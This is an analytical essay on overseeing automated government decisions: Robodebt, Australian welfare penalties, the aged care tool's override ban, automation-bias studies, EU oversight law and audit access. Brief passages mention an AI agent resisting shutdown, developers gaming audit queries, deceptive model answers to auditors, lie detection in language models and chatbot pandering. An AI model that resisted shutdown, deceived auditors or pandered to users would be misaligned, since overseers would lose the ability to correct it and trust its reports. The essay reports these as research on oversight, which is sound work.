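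An earlier Australian scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, ran for more than four years. From 2015 the benefits agency took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what they had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency claimed they had been overpaid unless they could prove otherwise. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then truthfully reported no income while claiming benefits for the other six, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year.

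Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the law did not support debts calculated this way. An outside law firm reached a similar view in 2018, but officials left its advice in draft. The government did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019. The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed debts of about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

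Officials could have stopped Robodebt without an elaborate fallback, because benefits would have continued while they checked payslips or left the debts uncollected. But the government had counted on the savings, and people were notified of their debts in separate private letters, which made the fault harder to see. The cases suggest that a fallback makes it possible to stop quickly, but overseers also need to see the fault and be willing to accept the losses from stopping. DEWR later acted faster than Robodebt's managers and paused cancellations before its legal advice was final, but it too had continued for months on the grounds that the advice was only a draft.

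Robodebt also indirectly delayed a safeguard. The 2022 amendment required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on fairness and transparency in automated employment services. DEWR had a draft when the royal commission on Robodebt reported in July 2023, but delayed issuing the framework to stay consistent with the government's wider response to that report. The Ombudsman says the secretary could have issued the framework and revised it later. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and has not issued a final version.

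The right fallback depends on what the system does. If it only imposes penalties, overseers can usually suspend it and let payments continue, but if it approves payments, they need another way to approve them. When a cyber-attack disrupted British benefit services in late 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions continued regular payments and dealt with urgent cases by phone. It allowed people to backdate new claims where appropriate, and did not penalise those who missed appointments because of the attack. An agency could use the same measures while it corrected a model.

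### Why learned models are harder to revise

The Australian systems used fixed rules, so an engineer could in principle find the line of code that cancelled a payment. To revise a learned model, engineers usually have to retrain it, which can alter results that nobody meant to change.

Suppose a simple model estimates weekly hours of care as *k* times a frailty score. In its training data, people who score 10 need 10 hours and people who score 20 need 20, so *k* is 1. The agency then finds that people with dementia who score 10 need 16 hours, and retrains the model on equal numbers from all three groups. The value that minimises the squared errors is *k* = (10 × 10 + 20 × 20 + 10 × 16)/(10² + 20² + 10²) = 1.1. People with dementia now get 11 hours, still five too few, and people who score 20 get 22, although their estimate was already right. A written rule that added six hours for dementia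 would have left everyone else's result unchanged. A large neural network could fit all three groups, but its estimates for them would still depend on many of the same parameters, so engineers would have to test for side effects.

The records may also lack the outcomes needed to judge a revision. For example, a fraud model might score 10,000 claims, of which the agency investigates the 1,000 with the highest scores and finds 200 frauds. The agency doesn't know how many of the other 9,000 are fraudulent. If 2 per cent are, the model missed 180 frauds, and if 5 per cent are, it missed 450. A new model might select claims that were never investigated, and the agency would have no record of whether they were fraudulent.

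The agency could investigate a random sample of 300 of the unselected claims. If it found 15 frauds, it could estimate that about 450 of the 9,000 were fraudulent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 230 to 670. It would also have investigated 285 innocent people whom the model had not flagged. The equivalent experiment for organs would give some to patients chosen by lot, which is much harder to justify.

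Records can also preserve the fault that a revision is supposed to remove. In Australian decisions from 2022 to 2024, a third failure without an excuse always led to cancellation. A model trained on those decisions could reproduce this unlawful practice even if nobody had written it down as a rule.

People also respond to new rules, so overseers cannot fully predict a revision's effects from old cases. If an agency starts to review every claim in which income changes by more than 20 per cent, advisers may tell clients to report a large change in two steps. A test on last year's claims would then overestimate the number of reviews. If engineers later retrained the model on the new reports, it might learn to treat two small changes as suspicious, even when a person's income really did change twice.

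### Tests, parallel running and expiry dates

A regression test reruns a fixed set of past cases after each change and lists every result that differs. Two software errors in DEWR's system kept an estimated 1,165 people in the penalty zone too long. DEWR's IT staff had found the first error in April 2020. DEWR's fixes for the two errors created a third, which stopped the system from releasing people from the zone when staff removed a demerit. As a result, 73 people received 99 wrong penalties before a further fix in April 2024. A test case with a removed demerit would probably have exposed the third error before release.

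Yet the software would have passed the same kind of test in April 2022, because its results stayed the same after the amendment, even though they should have changed. To catch this fault, a tester would have had to write a case from the new law, such as the missed morning appointment, for which automatic cancellation was the wrong result. The Ombudsman's guidance recommends starting from the legislation in this way. This is slow because someone with legal knowledge must write the expected results and update them whenever the law changes. It also cannot cover every case, since a rule with 20 yes-or-no conditions has more than a million combinations.

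In parallel running, the new version runs alongside the old one for a trial period, but only the old version's results take effect. Staff then examine the cases in which the results differ. If an agency makes 100,000 decisions a month and the results differ in 3 per cent of them, staff have 3,000 cases to examine. At 20 minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours a month, or about seven full-time employees. The old fault also stays in place until the trial ends, so parallel running suits uncertain improvements better than the repair of a system that is unlawfully taking people's money. And the trial can't show how people will adapt to the new version, because nobody has yet received its results.

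An expiry date, like the one on the American lung weights of May 2026, makes someone decide whether a rule should continue. If DEWR's power to cancel payments automatically had lapsed every two years unless a lawyer certified that the software matched the law, someone would have had to compare the two. Expiry dates require regular reviews, and the certificate may become a formality over time. An agency may also miss the date, so it is safer to set an expiry date on an automated penalty than on the payment itself, because people keep their income if the penalty lapses.

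Agencies can also give staff a small share of ordinary cases so that some people still know how to decide without the system. If staff decide 2 per cent of 100,000 monthly cases at half an hour each, the agency pays for another 1,000 hours a month, and those applicants may wait longer or get less consistent results. In return, the agency has people who can train others in an emergency, and human decisions to compare with the software's. InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier* reports, from the Deloitte review, that New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden do not rely on high levels of automation in comparable systems. If that comparison is right, human decisions remain practical even in national programmes.

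### When nobody can afford to stop

An automated system can become very hard to stop once an agency has cut the staff who used to do the work, even if the system does not resist shutdown, as safety researchers fear a capable agent might. Suppose an agency decides 50,000 benefit applications a month. Each caseworker can decide 100, so the agency needed 500 caseworkers before automation, but now it keeps only 50. If overseers suspend the software, the remaining staff can decide 5,000 applications a month, which leaves another 45,000 people waiting each month. If new staff take six months to recruit and train, the backlog will reach 270,000.

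Suppose the software has a fault that wrongly refuses 1,000 people a month. A conscientious overseer might leave it running, because suspending it would delay 45,000 people a month. If 400 caseworkers were still employed, suspension would delay 10,000 a month and be much easier to defend. The overseer has the same legal powers in both cases, but each round of staff cuts makes using them more disruptive, even if nobody intends this, so it takes a larger fault before anyone uses them. A more capable AI system could make this worse by taking over work that no remaining employee has ever done.

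Overseers can limit the disruption by suspending only the harmful decisions. If the software refuses 10 per cent of applicants, the 50 remaining caseworkers can check all 5,000 refusals each month while the software keeps approving the rest. This works only if engineers have built the system to hold refusals for a person to check without also holding approvals, which is much easier to arrange before an emergency.

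Officials may reply that stability protects people too. Someone who receives a home care package may hire a carer or turn down a place in a residential home because they expect the funding to continue. Frequent revisions treat similar people differently depending on when their cases were decided, and each revision can introduce new errors, as DEWR's repairs did. Courts and legislatures often change rules slowly for the same reasons.

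This is a good argument for advance notice, and for letting people keep a benefit they have already planned around. It is a much weaker reason to keep an automatic penalty that the law does not allow. Pausing cancellations gave Australians in the penalty zone more stability, because they could rely on their next payment. The harder cases are revisions that correct an unfair allocation by taking from some people to give to others. A government can phase these in and protect existing recipients for a fixed period, but then the people who stand to gain must wait longer.

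## Overriding the result in a single case

Revising a rule can take years, and even a good rule gives some people the wrong result. An override can correct such a result at once. Australia included an override in a trial of the Integrated Assessment Tool for aged care, but withdrew it before the system started.

### How Australia withdrew the override

After the interview, one algorithm sets the older person's funding class and a second sets their priority in the queue. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), assessors have no legal authority to replace either result for ongoing home support, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. This has been the position since 1 November 2025, with a narrow exception for clients of a separate disability programme.

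Assessors could override the result in a small 2022 trial, in which actors played the older people. Officials told the Senate hearing covered in The Medical Republic that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024-25 budget. According to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, the department still promised an override in its early guidance.

Assessors learned of the final restriction on overrides just before the launch. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) includes the talking points that officials prepared for calls to assessment organisations. An updated manual, due out on 31 October 2025, limited overrides to short-term care and residential care. Assessors recommending ongoing home support had to accept the software's result. The override button stayed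 in the software, so the department planned to monitor its use and follow up with organisations that went beyond the guidance. According to the talking points, assessors could not override the result for First Nations people, but they could choose culturally appropriate tests within the questionnaire.

The department based the restriction on section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which lists the criteria for each class. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the section doesn't mention overriding. He sits on the committee that scrutinises such rules, and he said nobody had suggested to it that guidelines would forbid overrides. The department may still be right, because if the law places a person who meets certain criteria in class 5, a delegate needs a separate power to choose class 6, and the rules contain none. But a legislator could read the section without noticing that it stops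 assessors from overriding the result.

The evidence from the trials did not show that the software could safely decide alone. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed data from 22,002 trial assessments that began in April 2023. It mainly considered whether the data could support a classification that ran alongside funding assessments. It wrote that an important limitation of its opinion was that a person might still make the final funding decision, and it did not examine whether the software would perform well enough to remove that person. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect funding. Yet the talking points cited the same assessments to explain how anyone could know that the algorithm would give the right result without assessors' discretion.

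### The case for consistency

The government had reasons to distrust assessors' discretion. Greg Pugh, a senior health official, told the Senate hearing that people with similar clinical needs had received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024-25 assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of packages at the highest of the old system's four levels, but up to 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. He also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, says waits for an assessment have fallen from as much as ten months to less than one, according to HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026).

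The regional gap is the strongest evidence, because differences in people's health are unlikely to explain all of it. The unspent money is weaker evidence, since people may not have spent it because they couldn't find a provider. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that Rae blamed providers' limited capacity when critics raised a later underspend of A$1.4 billion. Shorter waits for assessment may also be due more to the new way assessments are organised than to the ban on overrides.

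The department can also point to its fixed budget. Assessors who sit with a frail person for up to three hours will probably raise results far more often than they lower them. If they do, each increase uses money that could have funded somebody else, and people whose assessors follow the rules closely wait longer. Allowing overrides therefore requires either extra money or a willingness to lower some results as well.

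But people who give identical answers may have different needs. Assessors conduct about 24 per cent of assessments by phone, and two assessors may score the same person differently. The questionnaire draws on 11 clinical tests, each with its own error rate. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, relaying The Guardian, adds that the department did not check whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. The software removes variation in how officials convert answers into funding, but not variation in the answers.

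The algorithm also ignores assessors' free-text notes, which help them draw up a support plan. An assessor who believes that the notes justify more help can affect the funding only through the scored answers. The department has since let assessors edit information after an assessment. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that this may reduce the effect of data entry errors but does not address whether the algorithm converts correct answers into the right class. An assessor who cannot record a disagreement openly may be tempted to choose a slightly worse answer, which would conceal the disagreement and distort the data that the department uses to refine the algorithm.

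Because there is no override, the government has had to handle exceptional cases by changing the rules. The priority algorithm repeatedly rated people with motor neurone disease, who can decline very fast, as less urgent than they were. On 3 June 2026, seven months after the launch, the government announced a separate priority pathway for them.

### What the review figures show

An older person who disagrees with the result has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department to reconsider it. Liao reports 989 such requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024-25 under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606.

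| Outcome | Requests | Share of those finalised |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer confirmed the decision | 92 | 15% |
| Reviewer varied the decision or set it aside | 132 | 22% |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 | 35% |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| No outcome given | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers changed 132 decisions. Critics can describe this as 59 per cent of the 224 decisions that reviewers either confirmed or changed, while the department can describe it as 22 per cent of the requests it finalised. At the earlier Senate hearing, the figure was 24 of 181, or 13 per cent.

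None of these figures is the system's error rate, because the applicants selected themselves. People who felt badly under-assessed had the most reason to apply, which pushes the figures up. Others may have accepted a wrong result because they were too ill to contest it or didn't know how the software had reached it. People who received too much had no reason to apply. To estimate the overall error rate, the department would have to draw a random sample of decisions and have qualified people reassess those cases without seeing the software's result.

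The figures are also little help in judging the algorithm's thresholds. If section 81-10 binds the reviewer as it binds the first delegate, a reviewer can correct a wrong answer about someone's mobility but cannot decide that a correctly scored person needs more help than their class provides. Reviews would then usually succeed because an input was wrong, and a confirmed decision would mean only that the department had followed the criteria.

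### The Ombudsman's report and the bill

The department published some of its calculation rules on 6 October 2026. A year earlier, one of its officials had written in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The official also explained that the legal rules covered the scores for independence and met needs, but did not specify the regression equations for the compounding factors, which combine several answers and give each a numerical weight. Anyone with training in statistics could follow these equations once the department published them, so the problem was opacity, which the department could have removed before the launch.

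In his report of 26 October, the Commonwealth Ombudsman nevertheless said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". He welcomed the October release but said it was unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. He also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, one for plain explanations, a route to review and public business rules, and the other for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. When the department cited its trials and consultations, he replied that they concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

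The Ombudsman's main proposal on overrides was a new law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. According to Social Mag, the report includes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The case shows how much harm a wrong priority could do, but not how common such results are. The report establishes that assessors have no remedy when they see an error. But the Ombudsman did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy or establish its error rate, so the report does not show whether a general override would make decisions more accurate.

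The Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026 would let qualified assessors vary a result that they consider wrong in their clinical judgement. It would also require decision notices to explain how officials used the tool, and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm got their case wrong. The Senate has passed the bill but the House of Representatives has not, so it is not law. The Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) dates the Senate vote to the morning of 2 July 2026. Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026) reports that the bill then stalled in the House, where the governing Labor party has a majority and moved to shut down debate. Other accounts differ on the bill's progress. Liao's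 article describes it as still before the Senate, while a politician quoted in The Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care* (2026) credits its passage to "Parliament".

The Labor senator Anita Green argued that unrestricted discretion to override results would make the system less fair and slow people's access to care. Her party prefers a narrower approach. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae promised a government mechanism for contested results as the Senate passed the bill. Assessors would refer exceptional cases to the head of the health department, who could change the result in the statutory role of System Governor. The Ombudsman doubted that this mechanism would be enough.

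In November 2026 a Senate committee made 19 recommendations in an interim report on the home care programme, including changing the law immediately to allow overrides at the point of assessment. Labor's senators reserved their comments, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027. Assessors still cannot replace the results. The government expects its route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due to reach Parliament in the first half of 2027.

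### When overrides add errors

The effect of the Senate's bill on the quality of decisions depends on how well assessors can tell a wrong result from a right one. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and 5 per cent of them are wrong. Assessors review every case, correct 40 per cent of the errors, and overturn 3 per cent of the correct results. They fix 2,000 of the 5,000 errors but introduce 2,850 new ones. The number of wrong decisions rises from 5,000 to 5,850, even though the assessors are far more likely to overturn a wrong result than a right one.

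This happens because there are 19 correct results for every wrong one. To reduce the total, reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a correct one, and these reviewers are only about 13 times as likely. The same people would do more good with a worse system:

| Results wrong before review | Errors fixed | Correct results spoiled | Results wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
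| 2,000 | 800 | 2,940 | 4,140 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 2,850 | 5,850 |
| 7,000 | 2,800 | 2,790 | 6,990 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 2,700 | 8,700 |
| 20,000 | 8,000 | 2,400 | 14,400 |

Nobody has published the corresponding figures for Australian aged care, so neither the ministers who defend the tool nor the senators who want to overrule it can show where that system falls in the table. Both groups are guessing at the error rates of the tool and the assessors.

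A count of errors also treats them all as equally harmful. If each of the 2,000 corrections fixes an error of A$15,000 a year, and each of the 2,850 new errors is A$5,000 a year, reviewers remove A$30 million of annual error and add about A$14 million. Overrides can therefore be worthwhile even when they increase the number of mistakes, as long as reviewers mostly catch the serious ones.

Choosing which cases to review can help more than making the reviewers slightly better. Suppose assessors refer 10,000 of the 100,000 cases because something looks wrong, and 25 per cent of these contain an error. With the same rates of success and failure, reviewers fix 1,000 errors and spoil 225 correct results, so the total number of errors falls from 5,000 to 4,225. This supports a route for exceptional cases like the one the government plans. The 2,500 errors in cases that nobody referred would remain,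 and a very strict entry test would leave more errors unreviewed.

### Experiments on human review

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested how people use algorithmic advice. Online participants read short profiles of American criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Some participants also saw a risk assessment algorithm's estimate. They made better predictions than those who didn't see it, but worse ones than the algorithm alone. They could not reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. The advice also shifted their predictions more towards high risk for Black defendants and more towards low risk for white defendants.

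In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen asked 2,140 lay participants to make decisions as well as predictions. Some decided whether to release defendants before trial, and others whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score made participants give risk more weight relative to their other aims. Green and Chen estimated that this shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent and reduced government aid by 8.3 per cent. A risk score can therefore improve a reviewer's predictions while making their decisions fit the policy less well.

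Participants in these studies were members of the public with no professional responsibility for the result. Experts also follow bad advice from automated systems, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

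Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other group's advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent on average and the second 73.3 per cent, although the doctors could ignore the advice and consult other sources. The trial was small, and a written case leaves out much of what a doctor would notice in person.

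Reviewers may also leave an unfair pattern in place. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Discrimination is seldom visible in a single recommendation. Someone has to compare many cases to see it, so overriding individual results is a poor remedy for it.

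The opposite failure is to override too readily or in the wrong cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most chose which cases to override no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better in both accuracy and fairness. They appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking details of a case. An average for all judges would have hidden the group whose overrides were worth keeping.

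### Where reviewers caught errors

Human overseers sometimes override the right cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer a child welfare hotline see a computed risk score before they decide whether to investigate a call. A technical fault caused the software to display wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the scores the software should have shown and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Nobody had warned the workers which scores were faulty, but they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history, so they had other grounds for judging the risk.

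Workers in the same county also reduced a racial gap in investigations. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined four years of decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the difference between the shares of Black and white children whose cases it investigated would have been 20 per cent, but workers' decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. In interviews, workers said they considered the family's whole situation and allowed for what the algorithm missed. The smaller gap does not show that each decision was better, and the effect on accuracy was less clear.

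A randomised trial in a courtroom also favoured human judgement. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, varied whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a risk assessment before setting bail. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse. This result and the study of bail judges can both be true, because they involved different places, algorithms and measures of error. The differences are a reason to test a particular group of reviewers with a particular system instead of relying on a general claim about people and machines.

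Officials don't always defer to software. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert, even when other evidence contradicted the advice. The civil servants took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually wary.

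### What makes an override work

The most plausible explanation for the Allegheny result is that reviewers had information the software lacked. A reviewer who sees only what the software used can just repeat its calculation or guess, while one who has spoken to the person may know a decisive fact. Australian assessors are well placed to know such facts because they have met or phoned the person, and their unscored notes may record, for example, that a daughter who provides care is about to move away. A reviewer in the department would know less unless the referral included those notes. Extra detail helps only if it is relevant to the error, and the apartment pricing experiments suggest that irrelevant detail can distract people.

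Reviewers also need time. Spending five minutes on each of 100,000 decisions takes about 8,300 hours, or five full-time employees for a year. Spending half an hour on each takes 50,000 hours, or about 29 employees. An agency under pressure to save money will be tempted to choose five-minute reviews, but that may be enough time only to confirm that the form is complete. Reviewing only selected cases allows more time for each, because half an hour on each of 10,000 referrals takes 5,000 hours. In Australia, the assessor has already done much of the work in a long interview before the result appears.

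People judge more independently if they commit to an answer before they see the software's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think first with 199 participants. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, but participants liked them least. An agency could ask aged care assessors to record the class they would choose before the software displays its own. This would not change who decides, and it would give the department its first systematic measure of how often assessors disagree with the software. Officials at the Senate hearing could not say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result.

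Authority to override a decision is of little use if exercising it is risky or tiresome. When Poland began using a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups, staff could change the assigned group but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. Staff lacked time and worried about how supervisors would react. A low override rate does not by itself show a failure, because the software may usually be right. But if overriding requires a written justification and agreeing requires none, busy staff have a reason to agree. Asking for a short reason in a sample of both overrides and agreements would reduce that pressure.

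Reviewers also need feedback. An assessor who never learns what happened to people after an override cannot tell whether their judgement is better than the software's, and years of practice may only make them more confident. In aged care, the agency could check after six months whether the person had gone into hospital, used the funding or needed reassessment. These outcomes are imperfect guides because extra funding can prevent a hospital stay. The agency could also mix test cases with agreed answers into the normal workload. If reviewers overturned 3 per cent of the software's correct results and caught 40 per cent of its errors, managers could use those rates to decide whether to widen reviewers' powers, train them or restrict overrides to the staff who use them well.

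### What the law requires

Many laws mandate human oversight without requiring such evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies from governments and other bodies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement.

Green concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Green also concluded that the policies therefore make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial systems, because a nominal human check reassures the public and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. An exchange in Australia resembles this shifting of blame, although assessors there lack even a nominal override. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment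 wrong* criticises the department for forbidding assessors to correct the software's mistakes and then holding them responsible for wrong results.

The first conclusion is somewhat too broad, because workers with independent information did catch errors in the Allegheny studies. It fits better where a reviewer has only the software's inputs and a few minutes. The second conclusion requires only that an agency can claim the benefit of a human check without showing that the check works, so it can hold even if reviewers catch some errors.

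Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, people can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the system, as it usually would for decisions about public benefits, that law must provide the safeguards, and Article 22 does not list human intervention among them.

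The word "solely" leaves room for evasion, since an agency could employ someone to approve every result unread. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a token review does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a benefit system might still fall under Article 22 if the official at the end of the process nearly always follows the score.

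Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and monitor results, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

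These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

Neither law binds Australia, and Article 14 might not cover a similar tool in Europe. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. The Australian scores and thresholds look like such rules, although the regression equations behind the compounding factors make the classification less obvious. The test in Article 22 is whether processing is automated, regardless of whether it involves AI.

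Article 14 requires that overseers be able to reverse a wrong result, but it sets no minimum for how many wrong results they must catch. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both for public review. For the Australian tool, the department could gather that evidence by running a trial in which some assessors can override the tool and independent clinicians reassess a random sample of the cases. The trial would take time and money, and some people in it would receive worse decisions than others. But both the ban on overrides and the bill to restore them rest on assumptions about error rates, which the trial would measure.

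## Outside audits, appeals and courts

Someone who reviews one case at a time cannot see that a system wrongly flags one group more often than another. The agency that runs the system could check for this, but may never do so. When Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, examined welfare fraud models in five European countries, the city of Rotterdam told the group that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The French benefits agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Outside auditors, complainants and judges can press an agency on such questions, but what they find out depends largely on the information they can access.

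### What each level of access can establish

| Access | What an auditor can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Count past results by group and compare them with what happened later | Why the results differ, and how the system would treat cases it has not met |
| Queries with chosen inputs | Change one input and see whether the result changes | Faults that nobody thinks to test for |
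| The model's internals | Read the parameters of a simple model, or search a network for inputs that make it fail | Why the designers chose their data and aims |
| Documents and data | Check the training records, code, earlier tests and reasons for the design | How the model behaves, unless the auditor can also run it |

Transplant counts, an output of the American lung allocation system, exposed its blood type error, but tracing the cause required the simulation behind the policy. People could query Britain's liver score through an online calculator.

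Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that queries alone are not enough. A complex system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors can miss a failure that only an unusual combination triggers. A limited number of queries can therefore prove that a fault exists but cannot rule faults out. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

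An auditor with access to a model's internals can search for failures directly by calculating which small change to an input would move the result most. The auditor can also retrain a copy to see whether a suppressed behaviour returns, or study what the network represents. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If nobody can tell from the network's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a list of even-handed answers. Auditors can also use documents and data to find shortcuts taken in development and decide where to look.

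Companies worry that such access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work on the company's premises or through an interface that runs their tests without releasing the model. Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors already work under similar restrictions.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the system. Evidence from queries definitely comes from the system itself, the same test still works after the developer rebuilds the model, and querying costs less than deeper inspection. They accept that queries cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, and mainly about how often an auditor needs more than queries.

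In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this by training small neural networks as auditors and varying the information they received. In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently 1,650 simple models treated two groups. Access to more of the models' internals reduced its average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was large enough. This makes sense because the gap between the groups is a property of the models' outputs.

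In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different, carefully chosen input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, no matter how many queries they made. On average, seeing the model's raw score improved the auditor's performance by 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, seeing the last internal layer added another 0.06, and seeing the first layer added another 0.05.

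The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. An auditor with access to one internal layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers. But auditors that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on averaged only 0.67 on other kinds, and extra access sometimes made this worse.

The models in the first two tasks had just five inputs, so the figures do not carry over to a real benefit system. Still, the results suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on what they are checking. To find out whether a welfare model flags one group too often, an auditor should first ask for a large number of decisions. If the auditor suspects that the agency is showing a cleaned-up version of the model, they need to see inside it, or at least compare its outputs with decisions that people actually received.

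### How many cases an auditor needs

If 2 per cent of a system's decisions are wrong, an auditor needs to check 149 random cases to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, because the chance that all 149 are right is 0.98^149, or just under 5 per cent. Finding no errors is good evidence that the error rate is below about 2 per cent, but in a system that makes 100,000 decisions, nearly 2,000 people could still have the wrong result. If the error rate is 0.1 per cent, the auditor needs 2,995 cases for the same chance.

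Comparing two groups takes many more cases. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of innocent people in each group whom the system wrongly flags. The number of cases needed in each group is roughly (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 - *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 - *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ - *p*₂)². With this number, the auditor will detect a real difference 80 per cent of the time (called 80 per cent power) and raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when no difference exists.

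| Wrongful-flag rates in the two groups | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 10% and 13% | about 1,770 |
| 10% and 11% | about 14,700 |

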